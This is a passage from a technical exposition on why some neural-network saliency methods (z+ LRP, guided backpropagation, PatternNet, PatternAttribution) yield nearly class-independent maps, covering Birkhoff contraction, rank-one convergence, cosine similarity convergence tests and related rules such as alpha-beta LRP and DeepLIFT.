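Here $R(A)$ is the largest value of $a_{ik}\, a_{jm} / (a_{im}\, a_{jk})$ for any two rows $i$ and $j$ and any two columns $k$ and $m$. It measures how far the columns are from pointing the same way. For a rank-one matrix it is 1 and $\tau$ is 0. For the worked matrix,

$$R(Z) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 9.33, \qquad \tau(Z) \approx 0.507,$$

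close to the halving in the table. The factors multiply along a chain, since $\tau(AB) \le \tau(A)\,\tau(B)$. For ten layers this gives at most 0.0011, and the exact value for $Z^{10}$ is 0.0010.

Kritchevski derives the multiplication rule from a sharper inequality. With $\alpha = R(A)$ and $\beta = R(B)$, it is

$$R(AB) \le \frac{(\sqrt{\alpha\beta} + 1)^2}{(\sqrt\alpha + \sqrt\beta)^2} ,$$

which he proves first for matrices of two rows and two columns. Rescaling the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$ doesn't change $R(AB)$, and after rescaling only one free number $t$ is left. The ratio then becomes

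$$R(AB) = \frac{(1 + t)(1 + \alpha\beta t)}{(1 + \alpha t)(1 + \beta t)},$$

which is largest at $t = 1/\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$. That maximum is the bound, and he then shows that matrices of any size reduce to this case. For $Z$ multiplied by itself, $t$ is 0.094 and the maximum lies at 0.107. The bound, 2.86, is therefore almost equal to the true value of 2.85.

*Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) writes the same factor as a hyperbolic tangent, notes that it leads back to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, and covers cones much more general than the cone of positive vectors. Here, repeatedly applying one positive matrix drives every starting vector to a single direction, as $Z$ drives both classes to (0.6, 0.4). If the matrices differ from layer to layer but approach a positive limit, the argument needs one more step, which *Positivity certificates for linear recurrences* (2023) gives in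 its account of Friedland's theorem. Once the matrices are close enough to the limit, each one maps a small cone around the limit's dominant eigenvector into itself, because the contraction outweighs their remaining difference from the limit.

Birkhoff's factor is less useful for a single layer of a ReLU network, because the z+ matrix has many zeros. A neuron with a negative weight on some input passes it no relevance, while another neuron with a positive weight does, so the row for that input contains both zeros and positive entries. *Convergence Rate Analysis of Ratio Consensus Algorithms with Column-Allowable Matrices* (2026) proves that $\tau = 1$ for any nonnegative matrix with such a row and no zero column, so a single layer is not guaranteed to contract the Hilbert distance. It cannot increase the distance either, since *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products*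 (2026) shows that no nonnegative matrix does.

Zeros from inactive neurons are harmless. An inactive neuron receives no relevance from any neuron above it, so its whole row is zero and we can delete it. *Projective convergence of columns for inhomogeneous products of matrices with nonnegative entries* (2009) defines a more general coefficient that allows for such rows, and this coefficient is below one exactly when the positive entries fill a rectangular block of the matrix. But the scattered zeros from negative weights still break up the block.

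Multiplying the matrices of two wide dense layers removes the zeros from the active rows. A neuron at the top of the pair passes relevance to a given active neuron at the bottom if at least one active neuron between them has positive weights connecting it to both. With random weights, each middle neuron has this pair of positive weights with probability 1/4. If 200 middle neurons are active, the probability that none of them has it is $(3/4)^{200}$, or about $10^{-25}$. The product is therefore almost certainly strictly positive on its active rows, so Birkhoff's theorem applies to the pair.

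The Hilbert distance is also stricter than necessary for comparing saliency maps. It depends on ratios between entries, so differences in pixels too faint to see can make it large. The vectors (0.01, 0.9899, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9899, 0.01) would look the same in any picture, and their entries differ by 0.02 in total, but their Hilbert distance is 9.2, about four times the distance between the two columns of $Z$. When a chain converges slowly by this measure, the maps may already look the same.

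### How many layers it takes

Contraction factors bound the worst case. To estimate the typical speed of convergence, we can fill an $n \times n$ matrix with absolute values of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The entries have mean $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi} \approx 0.60$. The matrix is the sum of its mean and its fluctuations. The mean is a constant matrix, so it has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value is $0.80\,n$. The fluctuations are a random matrix with mean zero, whose singular values are at most about $2 \times 0.60\,\sqrt n = 1.2\,\sqrt n$.

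The whole matrix therefore has one singular value near $0.8\,n$ and all the rest below about $1.2\sqrt n$. At $n = 512$ these are about 409 and 27, roughly fifteenfold apart. In one layer, the common direction grows at least fifteen times as much as anything perpendicular to it. A typical perpendicular vector does worse than the largest of the small singular values would suggest and falls behind about thirtyfold. (Matrices with negative entries whose average is zero have no such outlying singular value.)

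A z+ matrix has zeros where the weights are negative, so Gaussians with their negative half set to zero are a closer stand-in. Their average is 0.40 and their standard deviation 0.58, which puts the largest singular value about eight times above the rest at $n = 512$. The same averages give the typical cosine between the relevance of two classes after each layer:

| Layers passed | Absolute Gaussians | Gaussians with negatives set to zero |
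|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.9994 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.9999993 | 0.99996 |

After one layer, the relevance for the two classes is still quite different, because each class has spread its relevance according to its own row of weights. The difference drops sharply at the second layer, where the cone narrows mostly because of the law of large numbers. By then the relevance is spread over hundreds of neurons, so each neuron below receives an average of hundreds of contributions, and these averages are almost the same for the two classes.

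Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random nonnegative matrices and found that the product had converged to floating-point precision after seven steps. This agrees with the estimate for absolute Gaussians, where the cosine's distance from one shrinks about 900-fold per layer from the second layer on at $n = 512$. The distance should be about $10^{-15}$ after six layers and $10^{-18}$ after seven, and double precision rounds a number to one if it is closer to one than about $10^{-16}$. In single precision, the two classes would become indistinguishable after four layers.

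The overlap bound is far more pessimistic. Two columns of the zeroed Gaussian matrix have $1 - 1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.29$ of their probability in common, so the bound is multiplied by 0.71 at each layer and still allows a difference of 9% after seven layers. It is this loose because it must hold even for two walks that are each at a single neuron in every layer, whereas real relevance has spread out after the first step. The bound is useful for proving that the classes must converge, and the averages show how fast they usually do.

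The averages depend on the effective width, which is the number of neurons over which the relevance is spread. At $n = 64$, the largest singular value of the absolute Gaussian matrix is only about five times the second largest. In a ReLU network with random weights, about half of the neurons are inactive, and the active ones receive unequal shares of the relevance. Training can make the shares more unequal. In VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri traced half of the relevance in an animal's head to 24 of 512 channels, so the effective width there may be much closer to 24 than to 512. How close trained networks come to rank one therefore has to be measured.

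### Finite networks and convolutions

The theorem guarantees nothing about a network with a fixed number of layers, because its conditions concern the limit of an infinite sequence, and any finite chain can begin a sequence that meets them. For instance, 21 identity matrices followed by endless copies of $Z$ satisfy every condition. The infinite product has rank one, but the product of the first 21 matrices is the identity, which keeps the classes entirely separate. For VGG-16, which has 21 steps, how close the product comes to rank one depends on how much its own matrices overlap.

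In a convolutional layer, many columns don't overlap. A neuron in a 3 × 3 convolution takes input only from positions at most one step away in each direction, so two neurons three or more positions apart share no inputs. Their columns are therefore orthogonal, which is the case the theorem excludes. But neurons at the same position in different channels take input from the same patch, and their columns overlap much as they would in a dense layer. As a result, relevance can lose information about channels while keeping information about position.

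A 1 × 1 convolution is the extreme case. It mixes the channels at each position and never moves anything sideways, so its relevance matrix consists of one block per position, with zeros everywhere else. Suppose there are two positions with two channels each, and both blocks equal the worked matrix $Z$. Let class A start with 70% of its relevance at the left position and class B with 20%. After many layers the relevance is

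| | Left, channel 1 | Left, channel 2 | Right, channel 1 | Right, channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Class B | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The split between the channels is 60 to 40 in every case, and the split between the positions stays as it was at the start. More layers wouldn't change this. The product tends to a matrix of rank two, with one dimension for each position, and a chain of 1 × 1 convolutions on a 7 × 7 grid tends to rank 49. The later layers could then still determine how much relevance each position gets, but not how that relevance is divided among the channels there.

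Two of the three convolutions on the main path of each ResNet-50 block are 1 × 1, and they erase information about channels without spreading relevance across the picture. The logits depend on the average of each channel over the 7 × 7 positions, so the z+ rule gives each position a share proportional to the sum of its activations, weighted by the positive weights of the class. Two classes that respond to different parts of the picture therefore start with different shares. The 3 × 3 convolutions in earlier layers determine whether this difference survives.

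Each 3 × 3 convolution reaches one position further in every direction, so two neurons $d$ positions apart first share an input after $d/2$ such layers, rounded up. On a 7 × 7 map, opposite edges are six positions apart, so three layers are enough. At the full resolution of 224 pixels, opposite edges would need 112 layers, although pooling and strides shorten the distance by halving the grid. Sixt and colleagues distinguish local from global convergence and report that it is global on ResNet-50's 7 × 7 maps.

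Two walks can meet only if they share an input, but the overlap can be tiny. Suppose that each 3 × 3 convolution in VGG-16 spreads relevance evenly over its window. The steps then add up as in any random walk, and the largest are at the top, where neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. A walk from one position on the last convolutional map typically ends about 26 pixels from its start, horizontally and vertically. The receptive field of a neuron there, meaning all the pixels that can influence it, is 196 pixels wide. Walks that start 16 pixels apart would reach largely the same pixels, while walks that start 100 pixels apart would reach mostly different ones. Real weights and activations are uneven and may pull the walks together at a few strongly active places, but the convolutions alone give no reason to expect the classes to lose information about position.

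In VGG-16 the dense layers make up for the convolutions' lack of mixing between distant positions. Every neuron of a dense layer is connected to every position, so the columns of any two neurons overlap across the entire map. With random weights, about a quarter of the inputs have positive weights for both neurons. Relevance passes through all three dense layers before it reaches the convolutions. If the dense layers behave at all like the random matrices above, the relevance of two classes is already nearly the same in every channel and at every position when it enters the convolutional part. The convolutions can't separate the classes again, because a matrix with nonnegative columns that sum to one never increases the total difference between two relevance vectors.

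## Measuring how much of the later layers is lost

The rank-one theorem describes an infinite chain, so only an experiment can show how close a real network comes to that limit. Comparing maps before and after randomizing the weights gives a partial answer, because a map is the end product of the backward pass and doesn't show at which layer the influence of the weights above disappeared. Sixt and colleagues therefore kept the network unchanged and randomized the relevance instead, in a measure they called cosine similarity convergence (CSC).

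### Two random signals from the same layer

For one image and one backward rule, the measurement has five steps:

1. Run the image forward through the trained network and keep everything the backward rule needs, such as activations and pooling switches.
2. Choose a layer $k$ and draw two random vectors $v$ and $v'$, with an independent standard Gaussian number for every neuron of that layer.
3. Set $r_k = v$, carry it down with the rule, and record the relevance $r_l$ at every layer below. Then do the same with $v'$ to get $r'_l$.
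4. At each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the two recorded vectors. In a convolutional layer, do this separately at each position, using only the channel values there.
5. Take the median over many images and random vectors.

Top-down randomization of every layer above $k$ also changes only the vector that arrives at layer $k$. Here the random vectors start at layer $k$ and can be compared at each layer below it.

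The matrix $Z$ with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7) shows what to expect from a z+ chain. Start with $v = (1, 0.5)$ and $v' = (2, -1)$:

| Layers passed | First vector | Second vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | 0.60 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.55) | (1.3, −0.3) | 0.73 |
| 2 | (0.925, 0.575) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.88 |
| 3 | (0.913, 0.588) | (0.775, 0.225) | 0.96 |
| 5 | (0.903, 0.597) | (0.644, 0.356) | 0.997 |

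Some starting vectors never align with the others. For example, the entries of (1, −1) sum to zero, and $Z$ halves this vector at each step without turning it towards (0.6, 0.4). Gaussian vectors will occasionally fall close to such a direction, and the median limits their influence.

Real z+ relevance has no negative entries when the logit is positive, so it starts much closer to the common direction than a random Gaussian vector does. With 512 neurons, a vector of absolute Gaussian values has a component along the all-ones vector about 18 times as large as a typical Gaussian vector's, and this is the component that survives in a chain whose columns sum to one. CSC therefore tends to understate how similar the z+ maps for two actual classes are.

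### What a value of one proves

Under a linear rule, the relevance at layer $l$ is $r_l = Cv$ with $C = Z_{l+1} \cdots Z_k$. If $C$ has rank one, so that $C = c\gamma^T$, then both results are multiples of $c$:

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v), \qquad Cv' = c\,(\gamma^T v').$$

Their cosine similarity is 1 or −1, depending on the signs of the two numbers in brackets. The sign doesn't matter here, so we take the absolute value.

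Conversely, suppose the absolute cosine is 1 for every pair of starting vectors with nonzero results. Let $v$ be 1 at neuron $i$ and zero elsewhere, and let $v'$ be the same for neuron $j$. Then $Cv$ and $Cv'$ are columns $i$ and $j$ of $C$. If both columns are nonzero, they are multiples of each other. All the nonzero columns are therefore multiples of a single vector, so $C$ has rank one.

In a convolutional layer, step 4 compares the vectors position by position, so the proof applies only to the rows of $C$ that belong to one position. If the cosine is 1 at every position, each position has a fixed mixture of channels, but the amount of relevance there may still depend on the start. In the two-position example with 1 × 1 convolutions, the cosine between the two classes is exactly 1 at both positions but only 0.61 for the whole vectors. We therefore also need to compare complete maps.

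If $C$ had only two nonzero singular values, a median of 0.99 would mean that the smaller one is about 7% of the larger. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are still 0.14 apart, a difference that could be visible in a picture.

Singular values would measure closeness to rank one more directly, but they require the matrix $C$. For VGG-16, the matrix from the last convolutional layer (14 × 14 positions with 512 channels) down to the pixels has 100,352 columns and 150,528 rows. Its roughly 15 billion entries take up 60 gigabytes in single precision for each image. CSC takes only two backward passes. It also works for guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, which have no fixed matrix $C$, but for these rules a value of one does not prove anything about rank. It only means that the random signals tried so far ended up pointing the same way.

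The curves of CSC against depth jump at the last step, from the first layer to the pixels, which Sixt and colleagues attribute to the input having only three channels. Two random vectors in 64 channels are almost perpendicular, with a median absolute cosine of about 0.08. In three channels the median is 0.5, and with a single channel, as in a greyscale image, the absolute cosine is always 1. The jump is therefore not a sign that the first layer destroys information about the layers above, and CSC is better read at the first convolutional layer.

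### The 2020 experiments

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 200 images and five random vectors for each image. They also ran two tests on the finished maps. One compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen logit, and the other was top-down randomization. For both they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures $a$ and $b$ window by window:

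$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + \kappa_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + \kappa_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + \kappa_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \kappa_2)} .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the pixels in the window, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance between the two pictures' pixels in that window, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1.

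All three tests divided the methods in the same way:

| Test | Methods that ignore later layers | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random logit | SSIM near 1 | SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Top-down randomization | Maps stay similar | Maps change |
| CSC | At least 0.99 | No convergence |

The insensitive methods include guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, RectGrad, PatternAttribution and the three methods that use the z+ rule. RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed to reduce noise, passes a signal through a ReLU only if the signal multiplied by the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight in the backward pass by the matching entry of a direction estimated from data. LRP settings that let some negative relevance through are also insensitive, though they differ in how fast they converge. The sensitive methods include the gradient, gradient ×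 input and DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between a network's activations and those for a reference image. In their summary, Sixt and colleagues also count SmoothGrad and occlusion as sensitive. Occlusion covers parts of the image and measures how the score changes.

Scores between 0.4 and 0.8 are less informative than scores near 1. A window where both maps are blank scores 1, because the means agree and the variances are zero. Two sparse maps that mark entirely different pixels can therefore have a fairly high average. The gap between the two groups is clear, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a method ignores 80% of the class.

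Sixt and colleagues explained the same photograph with the z+ rule on VGG-16, once for the class "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". After normalization, the two maps differed by 0.000371, about a tenth of one brightness step on a screen with 256 levels. The maps are far closer than a cosine of 0.99 would require, as we would expect if z+ relevance, being nonnegative, starts near the common direction.

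For guided backpropagation, the CSC result is stronger than the earlier derivation can explain. Clipping alone makes independent signals more alike at each layer, but slowly. In wide layers with random weights, the signals would need about fifty layers to reach a cosine of 0.99, and VGG-16 has only sixteen, so something else must also pull them together. One candidate is the dependence between a layer's weights and its forward mask, which gives every backward signal a component along the layer's activations, regardless of the class.

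*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (December 2020) found the same division with its own measure of class-sensitivity. It reports that the maps for different outputs were significantly similar under guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z+ rule. The comparison methods' maps did change with the output, but according to the paper this doesn't make those methods class-sensitive.

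### A bug in the 2018 study

In Adebayo and colleagues' original tests, guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even after randomization had reached the first layers. None of the theories predicts this, because new first-layer filters should produce a different map, as Nie and colleagues had found on VGG-16.

The invariance came from the coding error that Sixt and colleagues found. With the error corrected, the finding is narrower and easier to explain, because guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers but not the upper ones. This is still a flaw in the method, since the upper layers determine the class.

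### What the tests can't settle

A high CSC shows that the starting signal has little effect on the direction of the relevance, but not whether that direction is a good explanation. A rule that always returned the input image would score 1, and so would one that always returned a blob in the centre. A rule that picked out exactly the pixels the network relies on would also score 1 if those pixels were the same for all classes.

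Low scores are also hard to interpret. In a random network, the gradient maps for two classes are unrelated noise, and they would pass all three tests. *Finding the right XAI method*, a 2023 guide to evaluating explanations in climate science, addresses this problem in its random baseline. For most metrics, the baseline uses a new random map for each explanation. In the randomization tests, a new map would always differ from the last one and get an excellent score, so the baseline keeps one map fixed while the network changes.

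A second limit is the choice of starting vectors. Gaussian vectors put relevance on every neuron, and random weights in a dense layer do roughly the same. Zheng and colleagues instead removed weights from the top layers of VGG-16, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the dense layer and the first row and column of each convolution kernel. The maps lost far more content than under randomization, with both the z+ rule and guided backpropagation. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the rank-one account, which they read as predicting that no change to the top weights can matter.

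That reading is too strong for a network of finite depth. In VGG-16's first dense layer, 0.25% of the 25,088 inputs is 63 neurons. Relevance that enters the convolutional layers through so few neurons can be concentrated at a few positions, and the convolutions may not spread it to the rest of the image. The map could then lose most of its content even if CSC were close to 1 at every position. Zheng and colleagues' result does show that insensitivity to random weights is a narrower property than insensitivity to weights in general, and CSC measures something close to the narrower property.

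The choice of images also affects the results, at least for top-down randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) recast the test as a causal question, used pictures with several objects, and argued that the tasks in the original experiments introduced confounding. If a picture contains one object and little else, the maps for a trained and a random network may agree because both mark that object. This objection applies more to the random logit test than to CSC, because CSC compares two signals in the same trained network and covers hidden layers as well as pixels.

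### What later work took over

CSC seems to have had little uptake since 2020, but the simpler random logit test spread. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), which examines how reliable such tests are, credits the test to Sixt and colleagues and defines it as the SSIM between the map for the correct label and the map for another class. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) rewrote networks into equivalent forms that suit propagation rules better, and had already used the test as its randomization metric on VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121.

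The test needs more care outside ordinary photographs with one label. A satellite image may show several kinds of land cover, and the labels may depend on each other. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote sensing, warns that a class shared between the target and the comparison can then dominate both maps. This makes the similarity disproportionately high, so a method could fail the test for a reason unrelated to its backward rule.

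The closest recent relative of CSC comes from work on transformers, the networks behind most language models, which combine information from different parts of their input through matrices of attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, after averaging each with the identity matrix to allow for the residual connection. All entries are nonnegative and every row sums to one, so the product is a chain like that of the z+ rule, with rows and columns exchanged. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure its closeness to rank one with the Dobrushin coefficient:

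$$\kappa(R) = 1 - \min_{i,k} \sum_j \min\{R_{ij}, R_{kj}\} .$$

This is one minus the overlap $\omega$ used earlier to bound the distance between two walks, now computed for the whole product. With $d$ input variables and $v$ the average of the rows of $R$, they prove that

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij} - v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(d-1)}{d}\,\kappa(R),$$

so a small coefficient guarantees that every row is close to $v$. For the matrix $Z$ above, written with its columns as rows, all three quantities equal 0.5. Unlike CSC, the coefficient covers every possible start rather than a random sample. It is affordable here because the networks work on tables of measurements with one token per variable, which keeps $R$ small.

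In Biccari and colleagues' transformers, which were trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the product came closer to rank one with depth. They point out that multiplying such matrices can produce a rank-one form by itself, so the form alone is not evidence of learning or of relevance to the task. Trained and randomly initialized models had different common rows $v$, so training influences the shared direction. But the ranking of the variables by $v$ agreed only weakly with a ranking by gradient-based attribution scores, apart from some variables near the top.

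## Rules that keep negative relevance

The rank-one theorem covers only matrices without negative entries, so an obvious remedy is to pass negative relevance back as well. Sixt and colleagues call negative relevance crucial for avoiding the collapse, but it isn't always enough. A matrix with negative entries can also stretch one direction far more than the others, and some rules that use such matrices still return nearly the same map for every class.

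### The basic rule is gradient × input

The basic rule of LRP shares a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to all their contributions, whatever the sign:

$$(Z_l)_{ij} = \frac{(W_l)_{ji}\,h_{l-1,i}}{\sum_m (W_l)_{jm}\,h_{l-1,m}} .$$

If the bias counts as an input, the denominator for an active neuron is simply its activation $h_{l,j}$. Write the relevance as $r_{l,j} = h_{l,j}\,c_{l,j}$, as for the z+ rule. The activation cancels, which leaves

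$$c_{l-1} = W_l^T M_l\, c_l .$$

This is the gradient's recursion, started from the same vector $v_k$, so the map is the gradient multiplied entry by entry by the image. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, state this equivalence for networks of ReLUs and max-pooling. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, add the condition that the rule is not modified for numerical stability.

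In the two-pixel network, the logit of class 2 receives −1 from the first hidden neuron and 3 from the second, so $r_1 = (-1, 3)$. The columns of $Z_1$ are now (2, −1) and (2/3, 1/3), and the pixels get

$$-1 \cdot (2, -1) + 3 \cdot (2/3, 1/3) = (0, 2).$$

The basic rule's columns sum to one, as the z+ rule's do, but the basic rule doesn't pull the classes together. Suppose two relevance vectors at the hidden layer differ by (1, −1). The z+ matrix shrinks the difference to (1/3, −1/3), while the basic rule enlarges it to (4/3, −4/3). Consistent with this, the basic rule was one of the few for which Sixt and colleagues measured no convergence.

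### Weighting positive and negative contributions

LRP's alpha-beta rule treats the two signs separately:

$$Z_l = \alpha Z_l^+ - \beta Z_l^- , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

$Z_l^+$ is the z+ matrix, and $Z_l^-$ is built in the same way from the negative contributions. Both have nonnegative entries and columns that sum to one, so the columns of $Z_l$ also sum to one. (A neuron without negative contributions is an exception, since its column sums to $\alpha$.)

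Sixt and colleagues found that CSC still converged to at least 0.99 with the most common signed setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was considerable on ResNet-50 but weaker on VGG-16, and the maps were noisier.

They had chosen that second setting after a simulation that multiplied random matrices of the form $\alpha W^+ + \beta W^-$, where $W$ has standard Gaussian entries and $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold its positive and negative entries. The products still converged when $\beta$ was below about 4.

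A short calculation shows why there is such a limit. Take a neuron with $n$ equally active inputs and Gaussian weights. Each entry in its column of $Z_l$ then has mean $1/n$, because the column sums to one. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2)-1}\,/\,n$. If two relevance vectors have the same total, the mean drops out of their difference, and only the random part acts on it. One layer therefore multiplies the length of the difference by about

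$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2) - 1}{n}} .$$

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Factor with 64 inputs | Factor with 512 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

A factor below one means the classes grow more alike at every layer. The total relevance stays the same because the columns sum to one, while everything else averages out over many inputs. Nonnegative entries speed up the averaging but aren't required for it. For $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, the factor falls below one at about 128 inputs. This roughly matches the simulation, which treated VGG-16's kernels as 1 × 1, so its lower layers had only 64 or 128 inputs per neuron. A real 3 × 3 kernel has nine times as many inputs, but many of them are inactive or have small weights.

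The same calculation covers a newer variant, the gamma rule, which adds $\gamma$ times the positive contributions to the numerator and denominator of the basic rule. Binder and colleagues point out that it becomes the z+ rule as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. In a wide random layer, where positive and negative contributions nearly balance, the gamma rule is about the same as the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 1/\gamma$. The commonly used $\gamma = 0.25$ then corresponds to $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, and $\gamma = 1$ to $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. A larger $\gamma$ should therefore give a cleaner map that depends less on the class.

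Binder and colleagues also extended their weight-free bound to $\beta > 0$. With a starting relevance of 1, the positive relevance after $t$ layers adds up to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$, or about 2.1 billion for VGG-16's 16 weight layers and $\beta = 1$. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of $3^{16}$, or about 43 million. The absolute values in a column never sum to more than $1 + 2\beta$, so with $\beta = 1$ the total absolute relevance can at most triple at each layer. Both limits are too large to be of much use for a real map, whereas the limit for $\beta = 0$ is 1.

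In practice, the signed rule loses much of the z+ rule's stability. When Binder and colleagues compared averaged maps on ResNet-50, the normalized distance for the gradient was 2.1 to 3.1 times that for the z+ rule, but only 0.9 to 1.3 times that for the signed rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. On a small Swin transformer, the gradient's distance was 1.5 to 2.2 times that for the signed rule.

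### PatternNet and power iteration

Kindermans and colleagues approached the problem from linear models. In their example, an image has two pixels,

$$x = y\,(1, 0) + \varepsilon\,(1, 1),$$

where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $\varepsilon$ is a disturbance that they call the distractor. The weights $w = (1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly, because they cancel the distractor. But $w$ doesn't point along (1, 0), the direction in which the signal varies. The weight vector therefore shows how to extract the signal, not what the signal is. For this linear model, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation also return $w$.

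To find the signal direction, one needs data. The pattern of a neuron with weights $w$ and inputs $h$ is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[h]\, w}{w^T \mathrm{cov}[h]\, w} ,$$

where $\mathrm{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $y$ has variance $\sigma_y^2$ and is independent of $\varepsilon$, then $\mathrm{cov}[x]\,w = (\sigma_y^2, 0)$ in the example, so $a = (1, 0)$, as it should be. For a ReLU neuron, one version of the method computes the covariance only over inputs that activate it. PatternNet then runs backpropagation with patterns in place of weights, $r_{l-1} = A_l^T r_l$, where the rows of $A_l$ are the patterns of layer $l$.

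Kindermans and colleagues evaluated such directions one neuron at a time. They subtracted the estimated signal from a neuron's input and measured how well the best linear readout could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. In VGG-16, the readout predicted the output less well when the signal was estimated with learned patterns than with weight vectors. But even if the direction is right for every neuron, the map may not be good once the layers are chained.

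The problem is that all patterns in a layer contain the same factor, $\mathrm{cov}[h]$. Sixt and colleagues recognized multiplication by this factor as one step of power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Suppose the covariance has eigenvalues 10 and 1, and two neurons have weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the basis of its eigenvectors. Multiplying by the covariance gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which reduces the angle between them from 90° to about 11°.

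In VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest in almost every layer. The matrix chain therefore converges quickly to a single direction, and PatternNet was among the fastest-converging methods that Sixt and colleagues tested. PatternNet's patterns can have negative entries, so the rank-one theorem doesn't apply, but the shared covariance has the same effect. Sixt and colleagues grant that this convergence might even be desirable for a method meant to recover the signal. That defence works for a network with one output, but in a network with a thousand classes, the signals for "cat" and "dog" ought to differ.

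### PatternAttribution

The same paper derives an attribution rule from the patterns by choosing a root point for the Deep Taylor Decomposition. The root is the input minus its estimated signal, and the resulting rule multiplies patterns and weights entry by entry:

$$r_{l-1} = (W_l \odot A_l)^T r_l .$$

Here $\odot$ stands for entrywise multiplication. In the linear example, if $y = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, the pixels are 10.5 and 10.

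| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | 10.5 | −10 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 |

Gradient × input adds up to the correct total of 0.5, but the distractor dominates the relevance of both pixels. Kindermans and colleagues argue that such leftover distractor terms cause the noise in maps from the basic LRP rule, because the backward pass can't cancel the distractor as the forward pass does.

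Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution converges, because few theorems relate the singular values of an entrywise product to those of its factors. Instead, they took two measurements on VGG-16. First, the gap between the largest and second-largest singular values was considerably wider for $W_l \odot A_l$ than for $W_l$. Second, they checked whether the directions that one layer stretches most line up with those of the next. The top direction became more dominant between some pairs of layers under PatternAttribution, but less dominant for the plain weights.

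Their evidence comes from a single set of patterns, with the 3 × 3 kernels cut into 1 × 1 slices, and they list the single set as a limitation. Researchers can easily reuse one set without noticing, because both pattern methods take a stored set of patterns along with the network, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows for the iNNvestigate toolbox. The convergence measurement is firmer. It reached 0.99 for PatternAttribution too, although more slowly than for PatternNet.

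The formula for $a$ also gives a reason to expect this result. It implies $w^T a = 1$, so the entries in each column of PatternAttribution's matrix sum to one and are positive on average. Differences between classes therefore average out over many inputs, as they do under the alpha-beta rule, unless the entries vary too widely. When Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16's last layer, the PatternAttribution map they showed changed sign but otherwise stayed nearly the same.

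### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's contributions must add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference input, such as a black or blurred picture. Shrikumar and colleagues compute these contributions using multipliers, which are contributions divided by the change in the input that caused them. Multipliers obey a chain rule like that of derivatives, so one backward pass is enough to compute them.

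In the simplest version of the method, called the Rescale rule, the multiplier of a ReLU is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. The backward step is then

$$m_{l-1} = W_l^T \Lambda_l\, m_l ,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_l$ holds these slopes. Each slope lies between 0 and 1. So the step resembles the gradient's, with a slope in place of the on-off mask, and it keeps every negative weight. With an all-zero reference and no biases, the slopes are exactly 0 or 1, and DeepLIFT reduces to gradient × input.

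DeepLIFT's slopes also remove the jumps in gradient × input maps. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −10 and its input is 10.01, just above the threshold. Gradient × input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a zero reference assigns 0.01 to the input. Below the threshold, both methods assign zero.

A second version, the RevealCancel rule, can give a neuron one multiplier for the positive part of its change, $m^+$, and another for the negative part, $m^-$. An input that rose above its reference pushes the neuron up through a positive weight and down through a negative one. The step for such inputs is therefore

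$$m_{l-1} = (W_l^+)^T m_l^+ + (W_l^-)^T m_l^- ,$$

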